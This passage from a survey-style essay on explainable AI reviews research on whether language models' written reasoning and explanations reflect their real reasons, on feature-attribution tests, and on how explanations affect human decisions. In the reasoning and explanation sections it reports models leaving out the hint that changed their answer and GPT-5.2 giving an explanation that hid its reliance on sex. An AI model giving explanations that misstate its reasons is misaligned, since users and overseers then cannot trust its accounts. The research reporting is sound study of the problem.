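Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with dots, then seeing whether the answer changes. When Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, models differed widely in how much they relied on the text, and larger ones seemed to rely on it less. Size may not be the real cause, since the larger models may have found the test questions easier. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes later work in which the influence of the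 text depended on how much computation a problem needed and on whether developers had trained the model to reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which follows the effects of inserted errors, also links the role of the text to the difficulty of the task.

On easy questions, a model can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer. Work summarized in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls this "performative". It is consistent with the behavior of the driving models, which planned nearly the same path whatever their text stated because they could plan it from the camera images. It also suggests that written reasoning needs the most careful treatment when a decision takes few steps that depend on earlier ones. Approving or refusing an applicant on the basis of ten facts is such a decision, so consumer decisions are probably among the cases in which a model relies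 least on its written reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use such tests to challenge the hint test. They worked mainly with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these supposedly unfaithful texts with three dots. This changed more than a fifth of the answers in many of the settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the reasoning had mattered even though it left out the hint. They also show that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions it, presumably because the hint affects which arguments the model writes down. They consider many of the texts incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any account in words has to leave out most of what a network does.

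As further evidence, they generated many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of samples whose answer moved to the hinted option, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90 per cent in one model with 16 samples, though it stayed below 50 per cent in the other two. Hints in data tags or visual marks hardly ever came up, however many samples they drew.

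This measure is generous. If only 10 of 100 explanations mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one among 16 is about 84 per cent, but a user who reads a single explanation has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation played no part in producing the answer. But an explanation that omits the deciding factor still fails a user who wants to know why the model gave that answer, whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete.

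### Predicting a model from its explanations

Like DARPA's evaluators, researchers judge a language model's explanations by whether they help an outsider predict what it will do next. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The rule would be foolish, but if the model really follows it, the explanation is very useful because it lets people predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept.

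Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used a new test partly because the hint test becomes less informative as models improve and fall for fewer hints. They quote Anthropic's statement about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

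Their questions came from existing data sets on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who quit. A model might read a short description of a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its decision. A second model, the predictor, then received a similar patient who differed in at most two details, and had to predict what the first model would decide. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

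(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 78 per cent with them, it has gained 8 of a possible 30 points, which is a score of 27 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The result held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users. So the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but most of the predictors' mistakes remained.

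Any sensible remark about heart disease might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers conclude that the models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Someone who read only the first explanation would not have suspected that sex mattered. This was not the general pattern, however. In the questions about income, explanations were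 more likely to mislead when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did. Models apparently had more trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts than disclosing how they used the sensitive ones.

The test used short descriptions with a fixed list of details, and other language models made the predictions. A customer may lack the patience or background to use an explanation as well as those models did.

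### Training models to describe themselves

Models may have learned to explain themselves by imitating people. Developers could instead train them on true statements about their own behaviour. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to exam questions, then removed it to see whether and how the model's answer changed. The model then learned to give counterfactual explanations of its own answers by predicting these results.

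Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, was completely right in 8.9 per cent of cases. It predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, although about half the answers changed. Training raised its accuracy to 83.4 per cent, while a different model given the same training about Qwen reached only 58.1 per cent. The researchers also trained models to describe their internal states, such as by labelling a pattern of activity that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris as "city names". Here, too, a model generally described itself or a closely related model better than an unrelated model did.

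This is good evidence that training can teach a model to make accurate statements about specific aspects of its computation. But the training data came from existing tools for analysing networks, which make mistakes. The trained models also described themselves as they were before the training changed their weights. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) addresses that second problem. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B learned to describe its current behaviour rather than its earlier one, provided that at least 70 per cent of the training examples were true of the model at that moment. At 60 per cent or less, the explanations became poor.

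Success with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary use. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general questions. They collected more varied examples by having an AI agent search for unexpected behaviour in real conversations, edit the prompts and run them again. In one case, Gemma 3 read a program that defined randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the two inputs a and b. The words "max" and "min" had misled the model without any planted hint.

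Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such cases to train two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved, including on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data and on the hint test. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that was given the same conversation and no other information about them. When the researchers trained two small models on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

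This conflicts with the findings of Li and Mayne and their colleagues, and the tasks differ too much to settle which is right. The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to learn something from a model that an outsider could not work out. If a model has no special access to its own workings, its explanation is at best a well-informed guess that a second model could make just as well. Tools for reading a model's internal activity are not yet a reliable substitute either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three such tools to use on another network, and none of them improved its predictions.

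Researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in free text, which is closer to what users ask for. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour were often wrong.

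## Whether an explanation describes the model it explains

People need explanations because they don't know the model's true reasons, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They delete the features an explanation marks as important, keep only those features, randomise the model, or plant a cause and check whether it appears in the explanation. Each test relies on an assumption about how a faithful explanation would behave.

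### Deleting features and keeping them

In a deletion test, researchers remove the features that an explanation names and run the model again. In a keep-only test, they remove all the others. If s(x) is the model's support for its decision in case x, and R is the set of named features, the scores are

deletion = s(x) − s(x without R), which should be large

keep-only = s(x) − s(x with only R), which should be small

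These two tests can favour different explanations of the same decision. Suppose a bank's model starts at 80 points, subtracts 25 for a bankruptcy, and subtracts another 40 if the applicant has both a low income and a late payment. An applicant with all three scores 15 and gets no loan. One explanation names the bankruptcy and another names the late payment. Deleting the late payment raises her score by 40 and deleting the bankruptcy raises it by only 25, so the deletion test favours the late payment. The keep-only test favours the bankruptcy, because a bankruptcy on its own still lowers the score by 25, while a late payment on its own doesn't lower it at all. Both results are correct, since the late payment was necessary for the largest deduction and the bankruptcy was enough to cause a deduction by itself. An explanation that lists only "late payment" doesn't specify which kind of importance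 is meant.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that deletion, keep-only and a measure called infidelity can all contradict one another in this way. Infidelity treats a feature attribution as a set of predictions. The tester changes some features, compares the predicted change in the output with the actual one, and averages

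(predicted change − actual change)²

over all the changes tried. The applicant in the earlier loan example scored 20 instead of 80 because of a low income and a late payment. Three of the attributions she could have received predict these gains if someone corrects her record:

| Correction | Actual gain | Shapley values (25 and 35) | Surrogate, near cases weighted more (30 and 40) | Plain slopes (40 and 50) |
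|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 40 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Late payment only | 50 | 35 | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Infidelity | | 150 | 100 | 300 |

The surrogate does best over all three corrections. The slopes are perfect if the tester corrects only one feature at a time, and the Shapley values are perfect if the tester always corrects both. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's report of "low infidelity" unless it lists the changes the company tried.

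All these tests also assume that one can remove a feature without otherwise disturbing the input. A photograph with a grey patch, or a sentence with half its words missing, may be unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the missing part didn't matter. One remedy is to remove the features from the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often use explanations where they have no access to the model. The retrained model is also a different one, and it may have learned to use other features that carry the same information.

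### Randomising the model

A heat map for a photograph of a bird usually highlights the bird, but so would a simple program that traces outlines without using any model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test to distinguish maps that depend on the model from maps that could be made without it. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the first layer. For Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, this took 17 steps. After each step they made the heat maps again and compared them with the originals by how the maps ranked the pixels and how similar they looked. The last step removed everything that remained of what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

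Maps of plain slopes changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed on any network or data set, however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Backpropagation works like plain slopes, except that it sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Other researchers had shown mathematically that the method partly reconstructs the input picture.

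In the integrated gradients maps, the bird was still recognisable after several steps. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar when the researchers ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, but the similarity fell to zero almost immediately when they took this into account. The method multiplies the slopes by the difference between the picture and the reference image, so the picture shows through even when the slopes are random. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily miss that the model was worthless.

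In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer.

The test assumes that a useful explanation has to depend on what the model learned, which is hard to dispute if the aim is to find the model's faults. But passing it proves little. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because the speckle would change with the weights. Adebayo and colleagues offered the test as a way to reject methods, though later users sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image network, finds that the maps change a lot, and concludes that the highlighted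 regions are "indeed what the model sees", which doesn't follow from that result.

The failures seem to come from particular design choices. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising a model's weights changed the saliency maps from every tested method that left the gradients unmodified. It computed integrated gradients without multiplying by the input, which fits the explanation that this multiplication keeps the pictured object visible after the weights are randomised.

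### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also build the true reason into the model or the question, as with the snow behind the wolves or the hints in exam questions. This is the most convincing kind of test because they can check directly whether an explanation is right. But the test assumes that a method that finds planted causes will also find natural ones. Planted causes tend to be single, strong and easy to name, and the tester knows what to look for. One training method mentioned earlier helped a great deal on planted hints but very little on more general questions.

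An easier substitute is to compare an explanation with what experts consider relevant, such as the part of a scan that shows the tumour. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that this works only if the model relies on the right evidence. A faithful explanation of the network that looked for beds instead of drapes would have failed this comparison.

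### When methods disagree

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, which is a reason to test each one. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, because the methods use different scales. They cared whether the methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

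The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods on four data sets. One contained criminal records and risk scores from COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained a neural network to predict the risk score from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over slightly noisy copies of a picture, had a correlation of 0.001 across single pixels.

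Methods that disagree may all be faithful, since they may be answering different questions, as they did for the loan applicant. But people treat them as competing answers to one question and have no good way to choose. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When the two explanations disagreed, people chose SHAP 67 per cent of the times it was offered, and slopes multiplied by the input only 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how new it was. Another third were that the explanation matched the person's intuition, which means they chose it for its plausibility.

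According to the paper's summary, 86 per cent of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. That figure comes from a very small sample, the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two tried to measure faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could be useful if it leads to simpler models. But explanations can match and still misdescribe the model, and someone who sees only the explanations cannot tell whether this has happened.

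### What an attribution cannot reveal

People who receive an attribution usually want to know how the model would respond to a change, such as whether a slightly higher income would help, or whether the prediction for an X-ray would change if the hospital's watermark did. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

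The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a comparison group. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's number depends only on that feature's own effect.

If a model has only one feature, SHAP's value for that feature is the model's score minus its average score. Suppose two models both give 50 to an applicant who earns £30,000, and both have an average score of 60. SHAP gives her income −10 in both models. Yet the score can rise as income goes above £30,000 in one model and fall in the other, as long as they differ elsewhere in a way that keeps the averages equal. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near a given case and any attribution,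 some model has both.

In the worst case, therefore, no rule for reading these attributions is better than guessing. If a rule correctly classifies rising models 80 per cent of the time, it also misclassifies some falling models as rising at least 80 per cent of the time.

The result has conditions:

- The feature can take many values around the case, so a yes-or-no entry such as a late payment does not qualify.
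- The comparison group includes cases outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The model may be any member of a family flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together, as neural networks of reasonable size are.
- The user has nothing to go on except the attribution.

The result does not apply to linear models, because their attributions do reveal how they respond to changes in their inputs. It is also a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP usually misleads people about the models they encounter in practice.

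Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, including credit approvals and photographs of clothing. They changed one feature at a time, recorded how the network responded, and checked whether each method's attribution for that feature would have led a user to the right conclusion. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing, though this is a harsh test because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people read heat maps by region.

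Mistakes of this kind have appeared in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem shows that a value of zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

They recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs would detect this over 90 per cent of the time without false alarms, provided the user knows a limit on how steeply the output can change. For a single feature, such as an applicant's income, far fewer runs are enough. An attribution is a poor substitute for these trials when someone has a definite question and can run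 the model.

### Different models, different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that somebody happened to choose. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five kinds of model, four built from decision trees and one logistic regression, on three random splits of each of 24 data sets, for a total of 360 models. Thackshanaramana then compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, using only cases on which all five kinds made the same prediction.

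In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In 76.8 per cent, the models did not have the same top three features. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated as high risk, a tree-based model relied most on prior convictions and logistic regression relied most on age.

The models differed slightly in accuracy, averaging from 79.2 per cent for logistic regression to 82.7 per cent for the best tree-based model. Two tree-based models agreed more with each other than with logistic regression, with average correlations of 0.68 and 0.42. Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, partly because retraining one tree-based model with a new random seed gave exactly the same rankings. But retraining probably reproduced the same model, since the program that trains it uses no randomness in its default settings.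 Neural networks of the same design, which do start from random weights, disagreed with each other in 34.4 per cent of comparisons, so both chance and the type of model contribute to the disagreement.

Explanations can differ between models and still be faithful. If one model relies on age and another on convictions, faithful explanations of them have to differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and postcode carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another an equally good model that relies on postcode. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it cannot be stable. Ranking the two features as tied avoids this conflict, but then the ranking is no longer complete.

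The reason given to a defendant therefore depends partly on which software the developer chose. It may accurately describe how this model reached "high risk", but a different model could have reached the same result for another reason.

### Choosing a test by its purpose

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop looking for a single correct measure of faithfulness. An explanation can be accurate only as an answer to some question, and a list of features does not specify the question. They break eight existing measures down into three choices: which altered cases to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The tester must then justify each choice by the explanation's purpose.

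They try this on a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for choosing the main reasons to give refused applicants. The procedure uses Shapley's method to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved customer among the factors, then reports those with the largest shares. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's method assigns 2 of the 4 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

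Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this, but it fails when a model imposes a single penalty for either of two faults and the applicant has both. Correcting one changes nothing, so the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open, but they conclude that the applicant should be compared with a customer close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short. The bank's researchers had used a much stronger customer in their illustration.

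This is a sensible way to compare measures, but it works only if people state the purpose before they see the results. A company that chooses the purpose afterwards can pick the measure that makes its explanation look best. Research that Krishna and colleagues cite also shows that a company can produce harmless-looking explanations for a biased model.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin thinks that better tests are the wrong remedy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

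1. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be equivalent to the model. One could then use the explanation and throw the model away.
2. So any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.
3. The user usually can't tell whether a particular case is one of the places where it is wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten.
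4. For most high-stakes decisions, a readable model can be just as accurate.
5. So for those decisions, people should use readable models.

Rudin argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misstate its reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS calculates them without it. She also argues that a heat map can leave out too much. In her example, a photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute".

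The fourth premise is a claim about the world, and her main evidence for it comes from predicting reoffending. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information. Rudin's group developed a program that searches for the best short list of rules, and on data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this model:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
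- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It had about the same rates of correct and false predictions as COMPAS. Clerks are also much less likely to make a mistake when filling it in. If they get 1 per cent of entries wrong, nearly three quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

This is strong evidence that courts don't need COMPAS, but weaker evidence about opaque models in general. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it, so the three rules replace a secret model rather than a complex one. But she also reports that standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending no better than readable ones, and that in her own work on New York's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent. Caruana's pneumonia model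 supports the same conclusion. In Thackshanaramana's 24 data sets, logistic regression scored about three points below the tree-based models, but it is one of the simplest readable models, and nobody had tuned it.

Rudin also rejects the trade-off in DARPA's chart, because people who can read a model find errors in their data and end up with a more accurate model. She proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task.

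### Replies to Rudin

The first two premises hold for surrogates, which stand in for the whole model. But a statement can be true of a model without copying it. The counterfactual "With a normal income you would have scored 60" was exactly right for the loan applicant, and anyone able to run the model could have checked it. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a given person, and because relevant facts may lie outside the database. These problems limit how useful counterfactuals are without making them less faithful to the model.

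A surrogate that is sometimes wrong can still be good enough for some questions. An engineer checking whether a classifier relies on snow can tolerate an error in one case out of ten, because the pattern will show up in the other nine. A defendant has only one case, and the explanation may be wrong about it. Oh and Jin summarise work by philosophers of science who argue that a simplified model can give scientists real understanding although it is literally false. They accept this for explanations of opaque models, but only as a source of hypotheses. Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model shows how the model predicts a disease, not how the disease works. Readable models have the same limit, as the asthma graph showed.

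The fourth premise fails for images and language. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and she hopes to make such networks partly readable. Nobody has made a model that can translate a contract or hold a conversation and that a person can also follow from input to output. Her proposed rule applies only where a readable model is equally accurate, so it would not cover these tasks. People who use opaque models for them still need post-hoc explanations and ways to test those explanations. Lipton warns that some arguments against opaque models would rule out any system that matches human ability on complex tasks. A hospital that chose a simpler model to win its doctors' trust might give its patients worse care.

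Lipton also questions whether "readable" has a clear meaning. People ask for interpretability because they want to trust a model, discover causes, know whether it will work in new conditions, get information for their own decisions, or check that it is fair. A model can serve one of these aims and fail another. The single weight for vaccination in a linear model of flu risk looks easy to read, but it can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system, so it doesn't show whether the vaccine works.

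He also distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A person may be able to work through the whole model in a reasonable time, understand each of its parts, or understand how the training procedure behaves. A very long list of rules can be harder to work through than a small neural network. Rudin's three rules are easy to work through. Caruana's model of hospital readmissions has too many terms for that, with thousands of them, but a person can understand each one.

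## What explanations do to the people who read them

A short list of rules like Rudin's is its own faithful explanation, but a person can read a faithful explanation and still make a bad decision. Researchers have tested how explanations affect people in controlled experiments since about 2018, and the results seem contradictory unless one separates four effects, as DARPA's evaluators did. An explanation can make people like a system, help them understand it, help them make better decisions, or help them rely on it only when it is right.

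### Measuring the four effects

Researchers use questionnaires about trust and satisfaction to measure how much people like an explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for trust and understandability. Those ratings don't measure whether the maps would help the clinicians read a scan. Experimenters measure understanding by testing how well people predict the system's output.

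Whether explanations appear to improve people's decisions depends on what they are compared with. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups. One group worked alone, while the others received a language model's standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or the model's step-by-step reasoning. Comparing the step-by-step group with the physicians who worked alone measures the combined effect of the advice and the reasoning. Only the comparison with the standard-answer group comes close to isolating the effect of the reasoning.

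To measure reliance, experimenters have to count right and wrong advice separately. Following wrong advice is called overreliance. In an invented example, a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

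The explanations leave accuracy unchanged, but overreliance rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the system were right in 95 of 100 cases and people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise their accuracy from about 86 to about 91 per cent. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would report a success, even though people had become worse at noticing mistakes and would have been more accurate if they had copied every answer.

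### Seeing how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether readable models help the people who use them. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers, most of them helped by a model, estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of either eight features or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Both versions of the model gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

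In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Another 252 estimated the prices without a model. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at predicting its output. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely, although copying its predictions would have given them better estimates.

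The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, which made its price far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices typical of the whole country.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The researchers suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price if they hadn't been warned, but made no significant difference if they had.

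Rudin argues that people who can read a model find its errors. These experiments show that this doesn't happen automatically, but they don't refute her. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the model's weakness by reading its weights, which is how they knew to invent an apartment with three bathrooms. A developer searching a model for faults uses it very differently from a layperson paid $2.50 to price twelve apartments.

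Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found a similar problem with credit decisions. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues asked 8,860 British adults to imagine being each of five loan applicants in turn and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. They paid participants for correct answers. One version of the explanation described all the data available to the algorithm, and another named only the features that mattered. Two others combined these, and one of the two also included the exact rule.

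People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident judging its decisions, but on average they judged them worse. The description of the data worked best overall. It helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but made them worse at spotting wrong data, so it might not have helped the applicant whose file contained another customer's late payment. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information can hide an error, or lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how explanations compare with having none.

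### Explaining a piece of advice

By 2020 many studies had reported that people make better decisions when a system explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the system was much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, people with the system's help 75 per cent, and the system alone 87 per cent. The explanations might therefore have helped only by persuading people to follow the system's recommendations more often.

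Bansal and colleagues chose test cases on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks and ended up with about 100 in each group. In two tasks, people decided whether reviews were positive, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. The third task consisted of logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the system's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

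On beer reviews, the system was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when the system showed only its confidence and 88 per cent when it also highlighted words. People working with the system were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations never significantly improved their combined accuracy. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

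The arguments for the logic questions show how this can happen. The researchers had written a plausible argument for every answer they needed to explain, so even wrong recommendations came with one. By contrast, explanations of the book reviews made people more accurate when the system was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and they may have become wary after catching a few.

The researchers also tried showing people the best evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed less often with the recommendations it was unsure about, but their accuracy didn't rise, perhaps because someone who rejects an answer still has to find the right one. But they liked the help more. When a researcher had chosen the highlights for this version, 70 per cent found the system useful for beer reviews, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only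 how confident it was.

Medical training doesn't seem to prevent overreliance. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. About 73 per cent of their diagnoses were right without help. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps of the areas of the X-ray it had used.

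The researchers also tested models they had deliberately biased, which lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. One such model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians saw heat maps, which for this model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The maps showed the fault but didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy. This is strong evidence that a faithful explanation is not enough to prevent a biased model from misleading clinicians. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

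Nearly all the students in the husky and wolf experiment noticed the snow that LIME highlighted, but they had studied machine learning, and the researchers had asked them how the model worked. The clinicians, by contrast, were trying to diagnose a patient. Readers will recognize a highlighted bone as a warning only if they stop thinking about the patient and start to question the model.

People who know machine learning can also misread explanations. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reports on a study of 11 AI professionals at Microsoft who used popular tools for explaining models. The tools' charts sometimes helped them spot missing data. But some who couldn't describe what the charts showed still felt more willing to put the model into use, even when the researchers had manipulated the charts to make no sense. A survey of about 200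 other professionals found similar confusion.

Other medical experiments report small gains or test only correct advice. The review of medical imaging describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans each. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well, but the last gain was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is more favourable, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice, so anything that made people more trusting would have improved the results.

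### Teams of people and machines

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

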